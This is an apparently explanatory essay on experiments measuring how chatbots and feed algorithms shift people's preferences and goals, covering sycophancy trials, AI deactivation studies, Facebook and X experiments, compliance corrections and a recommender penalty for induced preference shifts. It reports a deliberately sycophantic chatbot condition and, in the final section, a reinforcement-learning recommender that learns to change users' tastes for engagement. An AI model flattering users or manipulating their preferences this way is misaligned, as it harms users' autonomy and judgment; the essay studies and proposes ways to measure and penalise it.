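The 11.4 is the gap on the first day. The 0.34, which also comes from the reported test statistics, measures how well first-day answers predicted last-day ones. People who chose AI on the first day were only about 34 percentage points more likely than the others to choose it on the last day.

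If the head start was due to chance, adjusting for it is the best method. Subtracting all of it overcorrects, because part of the gap would have disappeared anyway through regression to the mean. If the head start arose because different kinds of people stayed in each group, none of the methods is reliable. The personal group may have contained more people who were open to AI and would have warmed to it whatever they talked about.

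After adjusting for first-day answers, Shi and colleagues found that the odds of choosing AI at the end (the share who chose it divided by the share who didn't) were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.4. Regression to the mean can't explain this result, since it would have narrowed the gap between the groups, but the gap more than doubled.

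### How much the missing people could matter

The researchers enrolled 2,539 people. Of these, 1,911 completed the first survey, 1,394 finished the four weeks and 981 remained in the analysis. The researchers most often excluded people for missing too many daily tasks (644 people) or missing the first or last survey (535). They excluded another 101 for using the chatbot too little.

The researchers set their exclusion rules in advance, so they could not choose exclusions to suit the results. But attrition could still cause bias, because people decided whether to keep up with the daily tasks after starting on their topic. Those who found the personal prompts annoying may have been the ones who stopped.

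One way to see how much this could matter is to calculate a bound, meaning the most extreme result that the missing people could have produced. Suppose the 1,911 people who completed the first survey are the full trial, and each topic group lost the same share of its members. About 51.3% of each group are then in the analysis and 48.7% are missing, so:

share of the whole group choosing AI = 0.513 × (share among those analysed) + 0.487 × (share among those missing)

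| What the missing people would have chosen on day 28 | Personal | Non-personal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as those analysed | 43% | 19% | +24 points |
| Nobody missing from the personal group chooses AI; everyone missing from the non-personal group does | 22% | 58% | −36 points |
| Everyone missing from the personal group chooses AI; nobody missing from the non-personal group does | 71% | 10% | +61 points |

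If we assume nothing about what the missing people were like, the true difference could lie anywhere from −36 to +61 points. That range is too wide to be of much use.

The people who left could cancel the result only if personal conversations had the opposite effect on them. The most cautious estimate in the earlier table is 12.8 points before rounding. If the conversations had no effect on the people who left, the average effect across everyone would be 0.513 × 12.8, or about 6.6 points. For the average to be zero, the conversations would have had to make those people about 13.5 points less likely to choose AI.

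That isn't very likely, but it isn't absurd, because people who stop talking to a chatbot may well be the ones it puts off. The trial gives fairly good evidence that personal conversations make AI more attractive to people who can keep them up daily for a month. The average effect on everyone who might start daily conversations could easily be half as large.

### Assigned use and voluntary use

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, used the same trial to study loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use. In the revised version, from October 2025, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. But people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier, spent less time with other people and were more emotionally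 dependent on the chatbot, whichever condition they were in.

Participants chose how much extra time to spend with the chatbot, so the results don't establish that heavy use harms people. The average participant used it for 5.3 minutes a day, while the heaviest user averaged nearly 28 minutes.

A participant's partner might leave her in the second week. She becomes lonelier, and because her evenings are now empty, she talks to the chatbot for 20 minutes a day instead of five. She then appears in the data as a heavy user who became lonelier, even if the chatbot had no effect on her. Adjusting for how lonely she was on the first day doesn't remove the effect of the break-up, because it came later.

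Random assignment on the first day can't depend on a break-up in the second week, so only the comparison between randomly assigned groups supports a claim about what the chatbot caused, provided that attrition has not made the groups different. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Cathy Mengying Fang similarly said the researchers were wary of people concluding that more use will necessarily have negative consequences. She also pointed out that the study had no control group of people who didn't use chatbots.

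In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues compared the assigned groups after adjusting for daily minutes, and found that people who talked to an expressive voice were slightly less lonely than people who typed. But the assignment had affected the minutes. People who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and people with the expressive voice averaged 6.16. Someone who typed for 5.2 minutes a day was therefore a fairly heavy user for their group, while someone who talked to the voice for 5.2 minutes was a fairly light one. Adjusting for minutes treats these two people as alike, which is the same mistake as adjusting for job moves in a trial of career advice.

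The conditions may have made a difference even though the revised version reports no significant effects. For example, Fang and colleagues first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of conversations, so their before-and-after comparison would miss any effect that appeared in the first few days and then stayed the same.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that 21 days with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. With only 183 participants, the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. People who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported larger effects on their relationships, but they were not randomly assigned to see it that way. People who wanted more social contact were more likely to see the chatbot as human-like,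 and they may differ from other participants in many other ways.

### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

The OpenAI and MIT trial varied what people talked about, while Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied how the chatbot treated people's views. Their study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits. Many topics involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so that it would matter whether the chatbot agreed.

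All three chatbots ran on the same model, GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the sycophantic one to support the user's views. For the neutral one, they passed each reply through the model a second time to remove praise and agreement. For the challenging one, they added a hidden request to point out flaws in the user's reasoning.

The main comparison was between the sycophantic and neutral groups:

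| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the assigned chatbot over friends and family as a source of advice | 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No |

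People rated on a 7-point scale how inclined they were to ask friends and family for advice and how inclined they were to ask the chatbot. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group. Average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, so both groups were fairly satisfied. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the sycophantic group was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group.

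This comparison isolates the effect of affirmation well. Both groups talked to the same model equally often about similar topics, so neither the attention nor the time spent thinking about problems can explain the difference. But it can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied with their social lives or the neutral one made them more satisfied. The group without AI could have helped settle this, but its members answered only the first and last surveys, and the researchers measured satisfaction and advice-seeking in the weekly ones.

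The neutral chatbot was also less affirming than the ones people normally use, because the researchers had removed the model's usual validation. Comparing a sycophantic chatbot with an ordinary one would probably show smaller differences.

Attrition is less worrying here than in the OpenAI and MIT trial. About 15.7% of people in the AI groups did not complete all 12 sessions. If the sycophantic and neutral groups each lost that share, the satisfaction result would disappear only if dropouts from the sycophantic group were about a full point more satisfied than dropouts from the neutral group, a difference five times as large as the observed one and in the opposite direction. Comparisons with the no-AI group are less secure because only 10% of that group, who had no conversations to get tired of, dropped out.

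The difference in advice-seeking between the groups appeared early and then persisted. If the sycophantic chatbot had gradually changed what people wanted, the difference should have grown from week to week. The weekly question was also about the chatbot people had been using, so a higher score may just mean that people liked a pleasant chatbot more than a bland one. Only people's feeling that the chatbot understood them grew over the three weeks, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

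Ibrahim and colleagues think people became less satisfied with their social lives because the sycophantic chatbot raised their standards. People in the neutral group felt more understood by others than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 in the sycophantic group. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't randomly assign how understood people felt, so another effect of the sycophantic chatbot could be responsible.

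The sycophantic chatbot's advice was also more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice. Months of such advice could plausibly make people care more about achievement and power and less about other people, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure this. Their "self-enhancement" measure is about rating oneself more favourably than others, which someone could do without caring more about success. It is different from Schwartz's group of values with the same name.

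### Does it matter what the chatbot knows?

After six months of advising someone, a chatbot would probably have a good deal of information about them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such personalisation matters. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that had no information about them, one that received summaries of the previous days' conversations, or one that received a description of them based on a long questionnaire.

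Personalisation made no detectable difference to how close people felt to the chatbot, how intimate they said the conversations were, or whether they regretted sharing information. But closeness rose in all three groups by about 0.15 points a day on a 7-point scale, or 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. The average difference between either personalised group and the non-personalised group was at most 0.06 points. People also rated the chatbot as more useful and competent as the week went on, and by the end they found it more acceptable to share intimate information with AI or be friends with it.

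Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation. They may be right, but their evidence for the effect of exposure is weaker. They randomly assigned personalisation, but everyone had five conversations and there was no group without AI, so the effect of exposure cannot be separated from anything else that changed during the week. For instance, people may have got used to the questionnaire. If everyone had the topics in the listed order, the topics also became more sensitive, from the foundations of a healthy relationship to planning a difficult conversation, and this alone could have made the later sessions feel more intimate. To isolate exposure, researchers could randomly assign people to one conversation or five and give everyone the same questionnaires on the same days.

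After the first session, people with either kind of personalised chatbot were less willing to act on its advice than people whose chatbot knew nothing about them (d = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the questionnaire). The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the wording of its instructions to tailor replies may have caused the difference. The memory comparison therefore tests memory and those instructions together.

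These effect sizes look larger than Ibrahim and colleagues', but the two sets aren't comparable. Akbulut and colleagues divided each change by the variation that remained after their statistical model accounted for stable differences between people. That variation is usually smaller than the spread between people, so the same change gives a larger d.

The type of personalisation also seemed to affect how comfortable people were asking other people for advice. By the end of the week, people whose chatbot had a memory or had no information about them had become less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts. People whose chatbot had the questionnaire-based description did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a chatbot with so much information from a form seems obviously machine-like, so people are less likely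 to treat it as a substitute for a person.

### A new adviser is not a new life goal

The trials by OpenAI and MIT, by Ibrahim and colleagues, and by Akbulut and colleagues suggest that repeated conversations with AI can affect whom people want to ask for advice. This preference can change while their values stay the same. Suppose Irene now takes problems at work to a chatbot instead of phoning her sister, because the chatbot answers at midnight. She may still want to live near her parents and own a pharmacy one day.

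Taking advice from a chatbot may not reduce people's contact with others much. At the end of the month-long OpenAI and MIT trial, more than three-quarters of participants still chose a human, and at least 8% chose both a human and a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that people who used the sycophantic chatbot spent less time with others.

Changing advisers could still lead to goal drift later. Irene's sister sees their parents every weekend and mentions them whenever Bristol comes up, whereas the chatbot mentions them only if Irene does. After a year of midnight conversations with the chatbot about salaries and staff, living near her parents might matter less to her. But Irene might also have become more ambitious first, then avoided her sister because she knew her sister would disapprove. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign the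 advice, then repeatedly measure people's goals and whom they ask for advice over many months.

Akbulut and colleagues asked suitable questions, but only before the first conversation. People rated the importance of Schwartz's ten original values, and of making progress over the next five years in eight areas of life, including careers, relationships and health. Five days is too short for goal drift, but asking again afterwards would have shown how much such ratings move in a week of conversations about relationships, and asking a third time months later could have shown whether any change lasted.

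In that trial, the answers also formed part of the description given to the chatbot for people assigned to questionnaire-based personalisation. If a chatbot was told that Irene put her family first in January, it might keep tailoring its advice to that priority long after she would otherwise have begun to care more about her career. The advice would then have induced a shift by keeping her values the same, so no drift would be visible.

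## Experiments that change or remove a system people already use

The month-long OpenAI and MIT trial had no group without a chatbot, and such a group is getting harder to recruit because most American adults now use language models. People who never use them are unusual, and may distrust the technology or have no use for it at work. Their first month of AI advice may therefore reveal little about people who have relied on it for years.

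Researchers can instead recruit existing users and randomly assign some of them to lose access to the system or use a changed version. Most experience with these designs comes from studies of social media.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. A computer assigned 306 to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. All used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had said they would give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample leaves out anyone who would have refused that price.

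With a one-day control group, both groups had the same blocking software and the same kind of deal. This made it harder for participants to guess what the researchers hoped to find and gave the control group less reason to drop out.

A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, including those held on a phone. It could not detect Gemini use on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report it. Among those who finished the study, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully.

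| Outcome | 14-day group compared with one-day group (standard deviations) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | 0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 | No |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the ban ended | −0.16 | Yes |

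These effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the 14-day group was less lonely than about 54% of the control group. In daily surveys, the 14-day group also reported interacting with more people, and this gap widened over the two weeks. The gap in time spent socialising also widened, but its average over the period was not statistically significant. Mood and general well-being did not detectably change.

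The follow-up result is harder to interpret. The p-value implies a 95% interval of about −0.30 to −0.03, so the effect may not have grown after the ban. People in the 14-day group also reported still using AI 0.43 standard deviations less than the control group, though the usage data that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. They may have been less lonely because they had formed a habit of seeing more people during the two weeks, or because they had not fully gone back to AI.

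Uneven dropout is another reason for caution. By the end of the two weeks, 26% of the control group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, so the groups may no longer have been alike. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting the data, but reweighting corrects only for differences they had measured. The 14-day group could also earn an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 for the control group. In addition, people who have just gone without AI for two weeks know what they are supposed to have noticed. When the 14-day group was asked how their social interactions had changed, 42% of the answers described an improvement and another 42% described little or no change.

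The experiment did not measure values or life goals, and it was not mainly about life advice. Only 3.2% of the conversations participants shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. It does suggest that one way AI could affect people's goals is by replacing conversations with people they know. In about 8% of the answers, people said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. If Irene lost her chatbot for a fortnight, she might phone her sister about the Bristol job, and her sister would bring up their parents.

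Blocking whole sites also makes it hard to isolate the effect of advice, because it takes away help with emails and recipes too. If Irene's priorities changed during the ban, nobody could tell which loss caused the change.

### Leaving Facebook before an election

Zhao and colleagues borrowed their design from research on social media. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such experiment, which the researchers ran with Meta, the owner of both platforms. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the American presidential election. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for one week. The comparison therefore covers the five weeks when only the first group was away.

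People who left Facebook took less part in politics, mostly because they did less online. Leaving had no significant effect on an overall measure of political knowledge, although people may have known less about the news and believed less misinformation. It may also have reduced support for Donald Trump, but that result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Voter turnout, views on whether the election was legitimate and political polarisation hardly changed, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out large average effects.

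An earlier, smaller experiment by some of the same researchers found that a month away from Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections reduced polarisation. In *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Gentzkow suggests that people hear so much about politics during a presidential election that Facebook adds little. So removing the same system can have different effects depending on what else people are hearing.

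Deactivating Facebook seems to make people slightly happier. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a 2022 experiment in France, combines its results with those of earlier experiments, and estimates a gain of 0.05 standard deviations.

The people who agree to such experiments are unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than one in 500 were in the main analysis. Allcott and colleagues weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users in race, party and education, but they still couldn't tell how people who would refuse $150 to leave Facebook would have responded.

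### Changing the feed instead of removing it

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that left people on Facebook and Instagram but changed what they saw. For three months around the 2020 election, a random group saw the newest posts first instead of the normal feed, which is ranked by an algorithm. More than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number of Instagram users took part, according to the journalist Mathew Ingram.

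Under the new order, people spent much less time on the platforms, saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and saw less uncivil content on Facebook. But polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a companion experiment with 23,377 people, in which the researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The reduction had no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures.

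For studying AI advice, changing one feature of a chatbot would work better than banning it. Two groups could keep using the same chatbot for work and personal questions, with a hidden instruction that makes one group's version ask what the user thinks before recommending anything. A difference in life goals would then be due to that instruction, not to the loss of a useful tool.

However, the company may change the system halfway through. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranked feed during the trial to limit false claims about voter fraud. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in the same period. Random assignment still kept the comparison fair, but the control group was using a temporary feed unlike the usual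 one. The same could easily happen in a year-long trial with a commercial chatbot. Researchers would at least need to record which version of the model each person used and when.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments only took the algorithm away, but Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also switched one on. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues recruited American users of each and paid them to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had started on the ranked feed and 1,206 on the chronological one.

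The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For the first four rows, positive numbers mean a move towards conservative or pro-Kremlin views.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| All attitudes to policy and current news | **0.12** | 0.02 |
| Priority given to conservative policy issues | **0.11** | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | **0.08** | 0.00 |
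| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | **0.12** | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The effects in bold are statistically significant. People's opinions moved when the algorithm was switched on but did not move back when it was switched off. For the first row, the p-value implies a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 for the effect of switching it off. If the algorithm had earlier moved these users' opinions by 0.12, seven weeks without it undid less than a third of that on average.

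Gauthier and colleagues have a good explanation. The ranked feed promoted posts by conservative activists, and some people who saw these posts began to follow the activists' accounts. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so these people still see the activists' posts after the ranking is turned off.

But the experiment turned the algorithm on and off for different people. Those who could have it turned on had earlier chosen the chronological feed, which was not the default, and they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. The effects were still unequal after the researchers reweighted the sample to remove such differences, but the researchers acknowledge that traits they did not measure, such as a wish for control, could play a part. Perhaps the algorithm had never had much effect on the people who left it on by default, so turning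 it off had little to undo.

### Why removal may not undo a change

The effects of AI advice could persist in the same way. If a chatbot persuades Irene to leave Leeds for the Bristol job, she will still have her staff, her targets and colleagues who talk about promotion after she deletes the app in July. A trial that removed the chatbot in July might find no change in how much she cares about achievement, even if the advice had made her care more about it earlier.

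Suppose a group of users would rate achievement at 4.0 if they had never had AI advice, and months of advice have raised their rating to 4.3. Researchers then take the chatbot away from a random half of the users for three months.

| What the advice does | Rating if they keep the chatbot | Rating if they lose it | Effect the removal trial finds | Full induced shift in those who keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
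| Its effect lasts only while people use it | 4.3 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Its effect is permanent and has stopped growing | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Its effect is permanent and still growing | 4.45 | 4.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

In the second row, the trial finds no effect even though the whole shift remains. A null result from a removal trial can therefore mean that the advice had no effect or a permanent one. This is a serious weakness for studying goal drift, where lasting changes matter most.

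Researchers could start with people who have not yet used AI for life advice, even if they use it for other things. They would randomly give some of them the advice for six months, then randomly take it away from half of that group. Comparing people who received the advice with those who never did would measure the shift in values. Researchers could then see how much of that shift remains without the advice by comparing those who lost it with those who kept it.

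### Correcting for people who don't comply

Some people will go on using a chatbot after promising to stop. Leaving them out of the analysis could bias the results, because they are unlikely to be typical. For example, someone in the middle of a career crisis is probably more likely to break the ban than someone with nothing to decide.

Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem by comparing people according to their assigned group, whether or not they followed the instructions. This preserves the benefit of random assignment, but it measures the effect of asking or paying people to stop, which is usually smaller than the effect of stopping.

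In a hypothetical trial with 2,000 people in each group, researchers ask one group to stop using AI for life advice for three months.

| | Asked to stop | Control |
|---|---|---|
| People who stop | 1,600 (80%) | 100 (5%) |
| Average importance of achievement afterwards | 4.24 | 4.30 |

The intention-to-treat effect is 4.24 − 4.30 = −0.06. But the request changed the behaviour of only 75% of the group, since 20% ignored it and 5% would have stopped anyway. If the request had no effect on anyone else, the whole difference must come from that 75%:

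effect of stopping = −0.06 ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = −0.08

Comparing only the people who obeyed with the control group would give too large a difference. If the 400 who ignored the request average 4.6, because ambitious people found it harder to stop, the 1,600 who obeyed average 4.15. That is 0.15 below the control group, nearly twice the correct difference, and much of that gap existed before anybody stopped.

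The correction for compliance applies only to people whose behaviour the request changed, so it can't be used to estimate how the 400 would have responded. It multiplies the estimate and its margin of error by the same factor, so it can't make a non-significant result significant. If the standard deviation is 0.8, for example, the 95% interval is about −0.11 to −0.01 before the correction and −0.15 to −0.01 after it. The correction also assumes that the request affects people's values only by getting them to stop. A large payment might violate that assumption, for instance by making people think more about money.

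Counting people as either compliant or not can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues counted a single message to ChatGPT as a violation, but someone who sent one message in 14 days had still nearly stopped. Dividing their loneliness effect of −0.10 by the 81% who complied fully gives −0.12, which is probably a little too large for this reason. Allcott and colleagues used a sliding scale instead:

compliance = (control group's average share of days on the platform − the person's own share) ÷ control group's average share

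If the control group uses Facebook on 80% of days and someone who promised to leave uses it on 20%, that person's compliance is (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 0.75.

### Giving people a reason to use AI or to stop

Researchers often can't control whether people use AI, but they can randomly offer some people a reason to start, such as a free subscription, or a reason to stop, such as a weekly payment or a reminder. This is called an encouragement design, and researchers analyse it with the same division. Allcott and colleagues' experiment was close to one, because people could log back in to Facebook at any time if they gave up the payment.

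If the encouragement changes few people's behavior, the trial needs many more participants. Suppose AI advice raises the importance people place on achievement by 0.2 points, and the standard deviation is 0.8. If everyone did as the researchers asked, the trial would need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If a free subscription leads only one person in ten to start asking for advice, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.02 points, and the trial needs about 25,000 people per group for the same chance.

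An email that offers a free chatbot to "help you get ahead" promotes achievement even to people who never sign up. A neutral invitation would be better, and the control group could get an equally long email about something else.

Results also depend on whom the offer persuades. A free subscription may attract people who are curious about AI but have no urgent decision to make, and they may be less affected than someone like Irene, who sought out a chatbot because she had a job offer. People who agree to stop using a chatbot for $40 a week may likewise have been getting little from it.

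### When advice reaches the control group

Most analyses assume that the group a person is assigned to doesn't affect anybody else. This assumption fails when participants get chatbot advice through friends or family. Irene might give up her chatbot as the study requires, then phone her sister about a job in Bristol. If her sister asks ChatGPT and passes on the answer, researchers would record that Irene had complied even though she still got the advice.

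Such spillover can be larger than the direct effect. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an experiment that showed Facebook users a message encouraging them to vote in the 2010 American elections. The message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and another 280,000 voted because of its effect on their friends, almost all of them close friends. Counting only the people who saw the message would have missed more than four-fifths of the extra votes.

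When people in the control group hear AI advice second-hand, the groups usually look more alike, as they do when controls consult a chatbot themselves. Something similar may have happened on Facebook. People with the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked by algorithm, so the algorithm could still influence what reached them. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists this among the explanations that Guess and colleagues gave for their null results.

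Researchers can reduce the problem by assigning whole households or workplaces to the same group, but they then need more people because colleagues and relatives tend to resemble each other. This design still doesn't show what would happen if everyone stopped at once. Allcott and colleagues note that if Facebook disappeared, news organisations might change what they cover. Similarly, if nobody in Irene's profession asked AI about careers, employers might advertise jobs differently and older colleagues might give more advice.

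### What the political results mean for life goals

In the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, there was no detectable change in polarisation after as long as three months, although the samples were large enough to detect quite small average effects. This is good evidence that changing what people see every day does not always soon change what they think. It is also a reason to doubt that a chatbot would transform people's values within weeks.

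Experiments that change people's feeds during a presidential election are much weaker evidence about life goals over a year. People also hear about politics from television, friends and campaign leaflets, so changing their feed alters only a small part of what they hear. By contrast, Irene's chatbot may be one of only three or four sources of advice on whether she should move to Bristol, and its advice is specific to her situation.

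In the X experiment, seven weeks of the algorithm changed opinions about current issues but not partisanship. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift. Values are probably more like partisanship, since both are broad and stable. A life goal such as owning a pharmacy may be easier to change, because a person can give it up in a single decision. This is only an analogy, but it's a reason to measure both values and life goals.

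A short trial could also miss a slow effect. If a year of advice raised the importance of achievement by 0.2 points at an even pace, the effect after three months would be 0.05 points. With 200 people per group, the margin of error would be about three times the size of that effect. And if the effect came mainly through a new job, as it might for Irene, a three-month trial could end before the job began.

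## Recommender models that estimate what users would otherwise have wanted

The experiments on Facebook and X measured the effects of feeds that people were already using. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict such effects before a company releases a recommender system, the software that picks which videos, songs or posts each person sees. The researchers use records of past clicks to estimate how people's preferences would change with a new recommender and how they would change without it. The difference between the two estimates is the induced shift, which the researchers calculate with a model instead of a control group.

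The method estimates tastes, such as a liking for cooking videos, not values. Carroll and colleagues also tested it only on simulated users.

### How a recommender can gain by changing its users

Suppose a video app shows Irene ten videos a day, either all about cooking or all about celebrity gossip. At first, she clicks on 50% of the cooking videos and 20% of the gossip videos. But after ten days of only gossip, she knows who the celebrities are, and from then on she clicks on 80% of the gossip videos.

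Over 30 days, cooking videos would get 150 clicks. Gossip would get 180, with 20 in the first ten days and 160 in the next twenty. Cooking's total would stay ahead until day 20, so a system trained to maximise the next day's clicks would show cooking, and one trained to maximise the month's clicks would show gossip. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over many steps. The second system can therefore learn to change Irene's tastes without being told to.

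Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why some tastes might be worth more to a platform. The platform may have more content that satisfies them, or people with strong tastes may click more than people with mild ones. In reality, Irene might delete the app during the ten dull days, which would make the strategy less profitable.

### Estimating the shift from clicks

The first step is to infer what people like from what they click on. Clicks alone are misleading, because people can only click on what they see. Carroll and colleagues therefore assume a rule for how people choose:

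chance of choosing an item ∝ its share of the feed × e^(β × how well it fits the person's preferences)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how consistently people choose what they like. Suppose β is 1 and Irene's preference scores are 1 for cooking and 0 for gossip. In an evenly split feed, she would choose cooking 73% of the time. In a feed that is 90% gossip, she would choose gossip 77% of the time, even though she still prefers cooking. The researchers can tell these situations apart if they have a record of what the app offered.

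Next, they train a neural network on many such records to predict how preferences tend to change after particular feeds. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they have the recommender pick a feed, simulate the user's choice, add that choice to the history and repeat. They average the results over many simulated futures. The old recommender may already have changed existing users' preferences, so another version of the model estimates their initial preferences and replays events from there.

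The forecast then needs a baseline. Using the person's initial preferences would make every change look suspicious. Carroll and colleagues instead use what they call natural preference shifts, which are ideally the changes that would occur if people could see all the content and choose freely from it. Nobody can observe those changes, so the researchers approximate them using random recommendations.

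Finally, they penalise the gap. They take the items a person chose and compare how well these fit the person's actual preferences with how well they would have fitted the baseline ones. The system is trained to maximise:

engagement by current preferences + a × engagement by initial preferences + b × engagement by natural preferences

In symbols, this is the expected value of Σ(xₜ·uₜ + a xₜ·u₀ + b xₜ·uₜ*), where xₜ is the item chosen at time t, and uₜ, u₀ and uₜ* are the person's current, initial and natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues set a and b to 1, which gives the three terms equal weight. This is equivalent to using their average, which is ordinary engagement (the first term) minus a third of its gap from each of the other two.

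Suppose that with random recommendations, Irene's click rate would have fallen steadily from 50% to 40% for cooking and risen from 20% to 30% for gossip. Showing her only cooking doesn't change her tastes. Simplifying a little by counting expected clicks, the month looks like this:

| Clicks over 30 days | Only cooking | Only gossip |
|---|---|---|
| By her preferences at the time | 150 | 180 |
| By her initial preferences | 150 | 60 |
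| By her natural preferences | 135 | 75 |
| Average | 145 | 105 |

A system trained with the penalty would choose cooking, although gossip brings 30 more clicks.

### What the penalty did in the simulation

Carroll and colleagues represented tastes and content as directions on a circle. Engagement at each step ran from −1, when an item was the opposite of what the user liked, to 1, when it matched perfectly. The simulated users' tastes started around 130°. The researchers made users choose more consistently if their tastes were near 80° or, especially, 270°, because a recommender can get more engagement from predictable users. With random recommendations, users' tastes drifted towards 80°, while the system trained for long-run engagement drove them to 270°.

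The table gives total engagement, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. "Short-run" systems looked only one step ahead.

| Engagement judged by | Short-run, no penalty | Long-run, no penalty | Short-run, penalty | Long-run, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

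The long-run system without a penalty scored highest when users' choices from its feeds were judged by their preferences at the time, but those choices scored −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences. Adding the penalty raised the score by initial preferences to 6.21.

Engagement falls from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% loss that few companies would call slight, though Carroll and colleagues do. The short-run system may be the fairer comparison, since most recommenders in use are of that kind. The loss is about 8% relative to that system's 5.71.

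The three scores add up to 16.05 with the penalty and 6.33 without it, but the penalised system was trained to maximise exactly this sum. The higher total shows that the training worked. It is evidence that users were better off only if the sum is a good measure of their interests. In the last column, the penalised system's content also suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than the ones they had by then (5.28), so it may have kept serving old tastes after they had changed.

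All these figures rely on the simulation's true rules for how preferences change, which nobody has for real people. When the researchers evaluated the same long-run systems with a model learned from clicks, the penalised one still ranked higher, but the estimated sizes were badly off. For the unpenalised system, the true gap between engagement by current and by natural preferences was 7.49 − (−1.09) = 8.58. The learned model's estimate was 5.58 − 2.05 = 3.53, about 41% of the true figure. A method like this could be good enough to choose between two recommenders but poor at measuring how much either changes people.

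### What the method takes for granted

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which manipulation would be rewarded, so their simulation can't show how often manipulation is rewarded in practice. Their simulated users followed a rule adapted from an economic theory, in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient given what they expect to see. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, and a model might need far more data to learn those effects.

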